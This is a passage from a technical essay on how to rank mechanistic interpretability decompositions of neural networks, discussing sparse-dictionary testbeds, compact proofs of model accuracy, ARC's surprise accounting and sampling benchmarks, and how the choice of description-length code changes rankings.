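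The *Sparse Transformer* testbed, a small language model trained on children's stories, allows a similar check on natural language. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once, so the output of each MLP is a sum of eight known vectors. The test was whether an SAE and a transcoder, each with 8,192 latents and eight active, could recover these vectors from the middle layer.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Match with the true vectors |
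|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

At the same number of active latents and the same dictionary size, the more accurate method also came closer to the true units. This was still true with only four active latents, where *Sparse Transformer* reports a match of 0.661 for the more accurate method and 0.378 for the other. Comparing frontiers would therefore have identified the method closer to the true units.

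The transcoder's error is only 1%, but its average match with the network's units corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions would have an average match score of about 0.24. So an explanation can be 99% accurate, with the right number of units and the right sparsity, and still have units that differ noticeably from those the network uses.

A more extreme case comes from the same testbed, whose creators trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one so they could study how neurons become polysemantic. The imitation has an error of 7.8% and an eighth as many weights, so it is a fairly accurate and much shorter description of what the layer computes. But each of its neurons mixes about 150 of the original ones. For example, one combines body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns.

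### When the truth loses

A false explanation can get the best score in a comparison either because training failed to find the true one, which would have scored better, or because the true one scores worse.

Training probably failed for the SAE in the *Sparse Transformer* test. The true vectors were among the dictionaries it could have learned, and they would have given no error with the right latents switched on, but its error stopped at 0.038. Training an SAE can end in a spurious minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Failed training may not be the whole explanation, because an SAE's simple encoder might be unable to pick the right eight latents from the output alone. Either way, a poor frontier may reflect the training and not the kind of unit.

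For the other possibility, Bushnaq and colleagues point to a theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share exactly the same starting or target neurons. If two circuits read along the same direction *v* and write along *u*₁ and *u*₂, their sum is

*u*₁*v*ᵀ + *u*₂*v*ᵀ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)*v*ᵀ

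which is again a rank-one piece. All eight circuits in a group can merge in this way, leaving 8 pieces instead of 64.

The merged decomposition is exact and has one active piece per input, like the true one. Identifying the active piece takes 3 bits instead of 6, and the dictionary is an eighth of the size. The merged pieces also pass the removal test, since each one is needed whenever any of its circuits is. Every measure discussed so far scores the merged decomposition as well as the true one or better, even though each active piece includes seven circuits that the input doesn't use.

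The true circuits do score better under the 2026 method's frequency penalty. If all 64 circuits are equally common in a batch of 32,768 positions, the combined penalty on importance and frequency is 7.0 per position for the merged pieces and 5.5 for the separate ones. But this penalty came largely from trial and error. Adding it to a comparison because it gives the right answer in known cases would mean deciding in advance what the right units look like.

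### Predicting the effect of an edit

An explanation is also more credible if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the network. Bushnaq and colleagues found several subcomponents in the four-layer model that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the write direction of one subcomponent with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. If the subcomponent does what it seems to do, the model should now turn emoticons into surprised faces and otherwise behave as before. The edit had the intended effect, with some side effects on other text.

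Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. They stress that they chose the task because the model had a few subcomponents dedicated to emoticons.

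The edit is more convincing than another accuracy score because it tests something the training loss never measured. But it mainly confirms that the subcomponent detects emoticons, and a neuron or transcoder latent that detects them might have worked as well. Making the same edit with each kind of unit and comparing the side effects would show whether the decomposition with the better frontier also gives better predictions.

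## Scoring an explanation by the proof or the surprise it saves

Understanding how a network works should let someone predict its behavior with less effort than running it on every input. Two proposed scores measure this saving. One is the length of a proof that the network performs well, and the other is the number of bits by which an explanation makes the network's behavior less surprising. Neither score counts active units, so in principle both can compare decompositions whose units have nothing in common.

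### From a brute-force proof to an empty one

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy over all possible inputs is 99.92%.

Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The proof for a particular network is the argument plus a record of the program's run. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

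The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. At the other extreme, a program that always returns 0% requires no computation, but it guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network.

Anything useful in between requires some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers (raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4) and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One of their strategies, the cubic proof, uses part of this knowledge:

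1. Take an input such as 12, 50, 7, 30. The right answer is 50. The last number, 30, is the position from which the head attends, and 12 and 7 are distractors.
2. Replace the distractors with copies of a single one, as in 12, 50, 12, 30 or 7, 50, 7, 30. The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of distractors can't do more harm than the worst single one. If the network is right on all such simplified inputs, it is right on the original.
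3. Check every combination of largest number, last number and distractor, assuming the least favorable order each time.

There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 of these combinations, before counting how many copies of the distractor appear. The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

An even shorter proof is too short to handle three numbers together, so it bounds the parts of the network separately and adds up the worst cases.

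| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Empty | 0 | 0% |

The averaging in the third row doubles the guarantee with almost no extra work. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose we need the smallest value of f(*x*, *y*) + g(*y*, *z*) but can consider only two variables at a time. When *y* = 1, f is 5 and g is about 0. When *y* = 2, f is 0 and g is about 5. The third variable, *z*, changes g by at most 0.1 either way. The true minimum is about 4.9, but minimizing f and g separately gives 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, because the two minima occur at different values of *y*. If we first add the average of g over *z* to f, the minimum is 5, and subtracting the remaining 0.1 gives 4.9. This works only because *z* has little effect on g, which someone has to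 discover by studying the network.

The saving over brute force grows quickly with the number of inputs. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy and takes under two minutes.

### Cost, tightness and faithfulness

Across all the strategies, shorter proofs used more knowledge of the network and gave looser guarantees. Gross and colleagues measure this knowledge by unexplained dimensionality, roughly the number of free parameters left to check by calculation. It is about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof, and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter ones.

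So proofs that used more understanding tended to give worse guarantees, which seems backwards. Gross and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. Among proofs of the same kind and length, a more faithful interpretation gave a tighter guarantee. The trend reverses in the pooled data because using more understanding means compressing the network more, and compression loses something unless the understanding is perfect.

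They tested this on sub-cubic proofs that treat the head's preference for large numbers as a single direction in its weights. That direction is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between networks. A higher ratio means the single direction describes the network better, and networks with higher ratios had higher guarantees. In the clearest case, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. This is decent evidence that the guarantee tracks faithfulness when length is fixed, but the test compares one interpretation across many networks, while ranking decompositions requires comparing several interpretations of one network.

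### Errors without structure

A proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts of the network could do. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It resembles Bushnaq and colleagues' search for harmful masks, but they could decide to ignore faults that only a very unlikely combination would expose, whereas a proof has to cover those too.

The head's attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and this product is close to rank one, so replacing it with its main direction causes only a small error. But multiplying out the matrices takes time, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix on its own. The parts this drops from each matrix are also small and look like random noise. But nobody has a short argument that they don't line up when multiplied together, so the error bound has to cover the case where they do. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger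 than the actual error, and the guarantee becomes trivial.

To see roughly how this happens, suppose every entry of the four leftover matrices is +1 or −1. The networks are 32 numbers wide, so each entry of the product is a sum over 32³ = 32,768 paths. The size of this sum is typically about 181 if the signs are random, but 32,768 in the worst case, where every path has the same sign. Each further matrix of the same width multiplies the ratio between the worst and typical cases by about 5.7.

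Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers. If so, an explanation can correctly describe all the structure in a large network and still yield a vacuous guarantee, because the rest of the network has no structure to describe.

### Rival explanations of the same networks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (later retitled *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to settle a disagreement. The networks have one hidden layer, and their task is to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which gives 14,400 possible inputs.

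In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead work with cosets, which are sets of permutations that a neuron responds to in the same way. Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices only shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors, and the neurons cover every pair of vectors in the set. If a network did exactly this, the right answer would outscore the others by the same margin on every input, so checking one input would be enough.

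The program uses an explanation to build an idealized version of the network. It calculates how far the idealized version scores the right answer above the others, and how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones. For example, if the right answer leads by at least 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could be as large as 6, the program counts the input as wrong, even if the network gets it right. Exaggerating an explanation doesn't improve its result, because the program checks it against the weights.

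Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and obtained these averages:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| Shuffled vectors, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Shuffled vectors, the 55% of networks without visible deviations | 91.7% | – |

They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, since it does not say how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

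The 50.4% is an average over two groups of networks, one with guarantees near 100% and the other with guarantees near 0%. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks deviated from the explanation, for example by leaving out some pairs of vectors. The averages in the table imply that the deviating networks had guarantees near 0%. Wu and colleagues identified the deviations only after the proofs had failed, so the 91.7% partly reflects sorting the networks after the fact, although the deviations are visible in the weights. They therefore learned from the failed proofs where their understanding was incomplete.

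*A Toy Model of Universality* observed, but did not explain, that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The new explanation also accounts for this difference, because the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first kind and 100 for the second.

The coset account's 0% is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Its idealized networks did score the right answer highest, but the bound on their distance from the real networks was larger than the margin. Wu and colleagues say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step. They also designed the proof for the rival account. They regard a high guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation and a low one as weak evidence against it. The reverse seems to be true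 of interventions on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

### Building proofs from a dictionary

Gross and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The recipe bounds the error ε at each layer *l* from the error at the previous one:

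ε*ₗ* ≤ *Kₗ* ε*ₗ*₋₁ + *tₗ*

*Kₗ* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and *tₗ* is the new error that arises when the layer acts on reconstructed activations. If every layer could double a difference, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors.

Part of the new error comes from latents that interact. Suppose one latent contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −2, so the neuron outputs 1. A proof that considers only the stronger latent predicts 3, which is off by 2. A proof that considered every combination of latents would be exact but far too long. So even if people can interpret the latents one at a time, as Ayonrinde and colleagues wanted, the next layer may still respond to them in combination.

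In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the strongest latent made up only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron on average. A penalty on the other latents during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, or to 80% with about 20% higher reconstruction loss. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. But so far the guarantees are informative only for single MLP layers, not for the whole model.

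Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use automatic verifiers to guarantee the accuracy of existing SAEs and transcoders, without considering proof length. For each text, they define a region of activations meant to cover versions of the text with synonyms swapped in, and the verifier bounds the error across that region. In GPT-2, the error bounds were larger in later layers. The errors found by deliberate attacks were also larger there, so the increase is not just due to loose bounds. When they fine-tuned one SAE to do well on this test, its error bound fell by about 90% and its number of active latents fell by 81%, to 13.9.

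Such a bound could replace the average error on the accuracy axis of a frontier, provided the explanations compared have the same target. SAEs had smaller guaranteed errors than transcoders, but an SAE only has to reproduce its own input. The verifiers also can't yet check a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff check each layer separately. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for automatically discovered circuits.

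### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. A proof must rule out every accidental interaction, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, mathematicians have not proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has found a reason to expect otherwise.

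ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and revising the conclusion if more turns up. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote one for the largest-of-four networks. He approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

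An estimate without a guarantee needs another measure of quality, and ARC suggests

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

with both terms in bits. The first term counts the free choices in the explanation that had to come out right. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still is once we have the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top half combines the inputs in a tree, the bottom half does the same with a copy of the inputs, and a final gate joins the two results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

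| What the explanation points out | Bits to explain | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise and 256 of them carry 256 bits. Stating that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. Because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, this reduces the total surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits.

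Next, we can compare the NOT gates in corresponding places of the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one half has a NOT at each place, and in later layers the halves always match. Each of these 15 separate facts takes one bit to state. Given these facts, the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.781. The resulting reduction in surprise almost exactly offsets the 15 bits added to the explanation.

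The last pattern is that the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND, and an AND wherever the top half has an OR. This adds 7 bits. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half. Since a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise is left. ARC built the circuit this way and otherwise chose its gates at random, so no better explanation should exist.

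### How this differs from a two-part code

The sum resembles the length of a two-part code, but minimizing each would lead to different explanations here. The shortest description of 256 TRUEs is "always TRUE", which takes almost no bits but doesn't explain why this circuit produces them. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and the goal is to explain what about it makes every output TRUE.

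Stating the whole circuit would take 45 bits, one for each of its 15 gates and one for each of their 30 inputs, to record whether it has a NOT. The explanation fixes 23 of these bits, so about one random circuit in 8.4 million fits it. (This count is not in ARC's post.) A receiver who had all 45 bits could run the circuit and would need nothing more. ARC's score would still count the 256 checks, because running the circuit gives no reason for the results to agree. When all the explanations were put into one code, the original MLPs had the shortest description. Surprise accounting helps with this problem because it doesn't treat having the original network as understanding it.

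If a network has memorized some facts, ARC accepts a lookup table of them as the explanation unless another explanation has a lower total. The number of bits also depends on the assumption that AND and OR are equally likely, and there is no such obvious starting assumption for a trained network.

### What a decomposition has to supply

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. But an SAE or a set of subcomponents is not yet the kind of explanation this requires, because it gives a separate list of active units for each input. A proof that went through these lists one by one would be no shorter than a brute-force proof.

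To shorten a proof, researchers need a rule for which units matter across a whole class of inputs, a way to calculate the output from those units with little compute, and a guaranteed limit on the effect of everything else. Such a limit does not seem achievable at present for the 2026 weight decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues' optimizer found masks that raised the KL divergence to 40 nats, so a proof that let the unlisted subcomponents take any strength would have to allow for at least that much. Using the subcomponents' actual strengths would avoid this problem but lengthen the proof.

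Surprise accounting requires units that yield probabilities. A list of active latents does not give the probability that each would be active, or how the latents in one layer make those in the next more or less likely. ARC suggests fitting a model of the activations that provides this information, perhaps along the lines of an SAE, and training it to minimize total surprise. The model would have to learn alongside the network to account for how training shaped the weights. ARC gives a full count in bits only for the small circuit.

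### From surprise to sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete standard. Before then, according to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC had no benchmark for when an estimate was good enough. Now, an estimate of a network's average output made from its weights and an explanation must be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

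A good explanation should make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate than random sampling does. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

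An explanation could pass such a test by containing the answer, much as a free selector can encode the answer in its choice of units. ARC therefore requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation may be about as long as the network itself, and people need not be able to read it. This standard therefore gives an explanation credit for reducing the compute needed for prediction, but not for being shorter than the weights.

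ARC has met the standard for networks with random weights. Its paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that tracks summary statistics, such as means and correlations, from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It doesn't need an explanation of the network, because random weights have no learned structure.

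Training creates structure that these statistics miss. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC expects the method to need extra "advice" about what to track for trained networks. One candidate is a compressed description of the weights, although ARC says this doesn't quite work in its present form. A weight decomposition is meant to provide roughly that kind of description.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director Paul Christiano writes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated math problems by testing it, but he can't predict that rate by analyzing how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks an explanation of a model like GPT-5.6 very likely exists, but that finding it would probably be much harder than training the model.

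## How far the ranking depends on the choice of code

Every description length so far depends on the choice of code, and that choice can determine the ranking. The worked comparison of subcomponents and transcoders is an example. The version here uses the smaller transcoders, with 4,096 latents per layer, and keeps the earlier assumptions of 128 active latents out of 16,384 and 144 active subcomponents out of 7,000. The rough formula for SAEs encodes each active unit with its own index, while the formula for blocks of directions encodes the active units together as a set.

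| Code | Subcomponents, bits per position | Transcoders, bits per position |
|---|---|---|
| One index per active unit | 1,839 | 1,792 |
| Active units as a set | 1,008 | 1,075 |

The transcoders' list takes fewer bits when each index is coded separately, but the subcomponents' list takes fewer when the code ignores order. Ignoring order saves 830 bits for a list of 144 units but only 716 for a list of 128. The code that ignores order is clearly better here because the order means nothing, but other choices between codes are harder to settle.

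### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data, seems to offer a way out. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s that the choice of general-purpose programming language matters only up to a constant. For any two such languages A and B, there is a number *c* such that

|K_A(*D*) − K_B(*D*)| ≤ *c*

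for all data *D*. The reason is that a programmer can write an interpreter for A in language B and put it in front of any program written in A. The shortest program in B is therefore longer than the shortest one in A by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same holds in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem.

The constant can easily exceed the gap between two explanations. An interpreter of only 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits. In the verb-agreement test, naming 200 neurons took about 2,520 bits and naming 200 SAE latents took about 2,750. The gap is 230 bits, or about 29 characters, so the theorem allows either list to be shorter, depending on the language. Grünwald warns that on small samples, the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

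More data widens the gap between two decompositions but doesn't guarantee that their ranking holds under another code. Over 500 million positions, a difference of 67 bits per position adds up to 33 billion bits, far more than any interpreter needs. However, the invariance theorem covers only general-purpose languages, and a list of active units isn't a program in one. The difference between the lengths under two restricted codes can grow without limit as the data grow.

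Switching to a general-purpose language would change what the lengths measure. The text, the network and the selector determine which units are active, so a program could compute the list of active units instead of storing it. For the subcomponents, this would shorten the message from 1,008 bits per position to 9.4, including the selector. The theorem would then apply, but the comparison would mostly be between selectors.

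In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to two-part codes for neural networks. They prove that some codes are universal, meaning that their shortest message is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. They caution that the constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex, while real models and datasets are finite.

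Their experiment also shows that training can miss a much shorter solution, a problem that a better code can't fix. They trained transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, using a training loss that measures description length. A network trained from random weights needed 2.8 million bits for its weights, while one that started from a solution they had constructed needed 870. Both were perfect on the training data, but on longer strings the first was 60.4% accurate and the second 100%. Both networks used the same code, so the 3,000-fold difference in length came from which solution training reached.

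### The tie under a joint code

In the toy model of feature splitting, where features A and B are each present 10% of the time, a code can create a preference between the two-latent dictionary and the split three-latent one.

| A and B together | Two latents, coded separately | Split, coded separately | Either dictionary, coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
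| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

A joint code assigns a codeword to each pattern of active latents. Both dictionaries have the same four patterns (neither feature, A alone, B alone, both) with the same probabilities, so they have the same entropy and tie under this code. The split dictionary's advantage in the second row and its slight disadvantage in the first come entirely from coding the latents separately. Any two dictionaries whose latents determine each other exactly also tie under a joint code, apart from the bits needed to store the dictionaries.

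A code doesn't have to be complicated to reach the joint figure. The sender can transmit A first and then use different codewords for B depending on whether A is present:

0.469 + 0.1 × 0.722 + 0.9 × 0.154 = 0.680

Ayonrinde and colleagues accept a similar code for birds and animals, where the bird feature never occurs without the animal feature. Here, B occurs without A on 2% of tokens, so their trees do not allow that code. Because of these exceptions, the two-latent dictionary's description is 37% longer than the split dictionary's.

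Blocks of directions benefit from a similar choice. Naming 8 of 8,192 blocks of four directions takes 89 bits, which is 273 fewer than the 362 needed to name 32 of 32,768 single directions. Fel and colleagues regard this as the main difference between the two kinds of code. Blocks can combine directions in fewer ways, however, and if an SAE's latents tend to fire in groups, a joint code could recover some of the 273 bits.

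### Whether separate coding is neutral

Ayonrinde and colleagues justify coding each latent separately by requiring that a reader can understand each one on its own, a property they call independent additivity. A joint code may be shorter, but its codewords refer to whole patterns of latents, which are no easier to understand than the original activations.

This assumption about readers is reasonable, but it favors some decompositions over others. An SAE's decoder adds up directions, so each latent contributes separately to the activation. Subcomponents add up as weights, but their effects pass through the neurons' nonlinear functions, where the effect of one can depend on another. A list that names them separately leaves out the bits needed to explain these interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues briefly examined the interactions and found signs that they are simpler than the worst case, but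 they consider the evidence far from definitive.

Separate coding therefore brings back an assumption about units, that the right ones are those a reader can understand one at a time. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* allows such assumptions, because the second part of its compositional description length measures how hard the components are to interpret, which depends on the reader's frame of reference. A ranking based on separate coding applies to one kind of reader, and it could change for someone who already knows that A and B usually occur together.

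### The same task under different codes

The choice of code also strongly affects the measured length of a whole network. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the 60,000 MNIST training images. The sender has to transmit the labels and can use a neural network to shorten the message, but the message must include whatever the receiver needs to know about the network.

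| Code | Length in kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 199 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% |
| Pruned and rounded weights | over 400 | 98.4% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% |

The figures marked "over" count only the weights. The variational code sends each weight only as precisely as the task requires, and measures the message's length against a probability distribution that both sides agreed on beforehand. In the prequential code, the sender transmits some labels without a network, both sides train the same network on them, and the sender uses that network to encode the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The sender never transmits the weights, but both sides must share the architecture, training procedure and random seed.

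Depending on the code, a network makes the message over 40 times longer or almost 50 times shorter. The rows use different networks, so not all of the difference is due to the code. But the code also changed the ranking, with small networks doing best under the variational code and an eight-layer convolutional network doing best under the prequential code. In theory, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes agree up to a constant on large datasets, but only under assumptions that deep networks usually violate.

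The prequential code also provides a way to measure a network's length without deciding how many bits each weight needs. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) subtracts the loss of the final network from the prequential length, and treats the difference as the network's description length. (*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls a similar difference the regret.) Suppose the first 1,000 labels take 3 bits each, the next 9,000 take 1 bit each, and the final network needs 0.5 bits per label. The network's length is then

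1,000 × 2.5 + 9,000 × 0.5 = 7,000 bits

however many weights it has.

Using this code for decompositions would replace the arbitrary 8 bits per stored number, but it would not work equally well for SAEs and subcomponents. A receiver could train an SAE on the activations already sent, but could not train subcomponents, because they have to add up to weights that the receiver doesn't have. The description length would also depend on the shared training procedure, and any assumptions built into that procedure would add nothing to the length.

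Abudy, Well and colleagues show in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) that the code for individual weights can matter too. They encode each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) has a shorter code than 0.02234 (1,117/50,000). The standard L1 and L2 penalties, which add up the weights' absolute or squared values, favor 0.02234 because it is smaller.

One experiment started from recurrent networks that solve small formal-language tasks perfectly, and used a search algorithm to modify them under each measure of simplicity. One task was to predict strings of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s. With the fraction code, the network for this task stayed at 139 bits, and its test loss was within 0.1% of the best possible. With the L2 penalty, it grew to 600 bits, and its test loss rose to 11.4% above the best possible. The test was somewhat circular,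 because some of the starting networks came from earlier searches that had minimized description length. But the search also shortened a hand-built network for nested additions from 967 to 431 bits without raising its test loss.

Abudy and colleagues also point out that a single weight with enough digits could store an entire body of text. Counting active units or active numbers would not measure that information, so a comparison has to include the precision of each number.

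### Short copies that explain nothing

Ordinary compression is a good test of any score based on bits. Pruning and rounding the MNIST network shortened its description more than 20-fold at the same accuracy, without making the network easier to understand. At 4 bits per weight, the MLPs of the four-layer language model would take 75 million bits, or 0.15 bits per position when spread over 500 million positions. If this 4-bit copy stayed within the tolerance, it would beat every decomposition on accuracy per bit.

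Coding units separately does not exclude the copy, because it is a single unit that is always on and needs no index. Requiring the unlisted parts to be removable doesn't exclude it either, since it leaves nothing unlisted. The penalty for active numbers does count against the copy, as it does against the original MLPs, because the copy uses about 34 times as many active numbers as the subcomponents. But that penalty alone would not rule out the small expert networks described earlier, which fail only when someone partly switches the unused weights back on.

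A score therefore needs to require both that there are few active numbers and that researchers can remove the unlisted parts in any combination without changing the output. These conditions exclude the rounded copy, the lookup table and the experts, and neither is defined in terms of latents or subcomponents. Researchers must still judge how many bits to add per number and how hard to search for harmful removals. A copy pruned to 3% of its weights would have about as few active numbers as the subcomponents. It would pass if it were accurate enough, but it would also be a much smaller network to study.

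Counting the numbers still measures the size of the weights, not the complexity of what they compute. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call a short description of the weights only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They regard their rank limit and frequency penalty as one possible set of proxies, and see no reason to believe these are the best.

A matrix can have high rank and still be simple to describe. A 768 × 768 identity matrix passes every number through unchanged, which a one-line program can do, but splitting it into rank-one pieces takes 768 pieces and about 1.2 million numbers. Shaw and colleagues describe a similar problem with matrices that store a program in MLP weights. These matrices are highly structured, but their rank grows with the length of the program, so low-rank pieces compress them poorly.

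The proxies for the two kinds of decomposition also leave out different things. An SAE's message omits how the network produced the activations, and a list of subcomponents omits how they interact. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly subcomponents influence each other, but such a graph alone isn't enough to calculate the network's output. One kind of decomposition could therefore have a shorter message only because its proxy leaves out more.

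### Ranking without trusting either side

The best-known reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that MDL does not allow just any code. Grünwald explains that refined MDL assigns a single code to each family of hypotheses, with length

L(*D*|*Ĥ*) + COMP

where *Ĥ* is the member of the family that fits the data best, and COMP measures how well the family can fit data of any kind, including random data. He gives an example from psychophysics, where two formulas relate the physical strength of a stimulus to how strong it seems. Both have two free parameters. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula, Stevens's formula fitted better 67% of the time, because it is more flexible. COMP corrects for this, but a parameter count does not.

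This simple version of refined MDL requires a limited number of well-behaved statistical models, and SAEs and weight decompositions don't obviously qualify. The idea behind COMP still suggests running each method on something with no learned structure as a control. When Blier and Ollivier did this by training on random labels, their variational code saved nothing over sending the labels directly, and the weights contained no information about the labels. For decompositions, the equivalent control is a copy of the network with random weights. If a method's frontier looks equally good on that copy, the frontier isn't measuring learned computation.

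A comparison that does not rely on either side's favorite code could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the receiver's task, the test text and a range of tolerances before training.
2. Choose several codes, including the one each side would prefer, and apply all of them to both decompositions. At a minimum, use a separate code, a joint code and several charges for active numbers.
3. Estimate each code's probabilities on one set of texts and measure lengths and accuracy on another. Include the bits needed to describe the code itself.
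4. Add baselines that favor neither side, such as plain neurons, a rounded copy of the weights and a network with random weights.
5. Test what happens when researchers partly restore unlisted units or change the replacement protocol, and reject explanations that fail.
6. Repeat the training with different random seeds.
7. Rank one decomposition above another only if its frontier dominates under every code, by more than the variation between seeds.

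The second step has some precedent. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses two codes to measure small classifiers trained on a network's activations, one that sends the classifier explicitly and one that sends it only implicitly.

The third step matters most for joint codes, which can become very large. Spread over 500 million positions, a table with one 8-bit number for every pair of units would add 0.4 bits per position for 7,000 subcomponents and 137 bits per position for the larger transcoders, which have 131,072 latents in total. With a large dictionary, a joint code therefore shortens the total description only if it captures a lot of structure.

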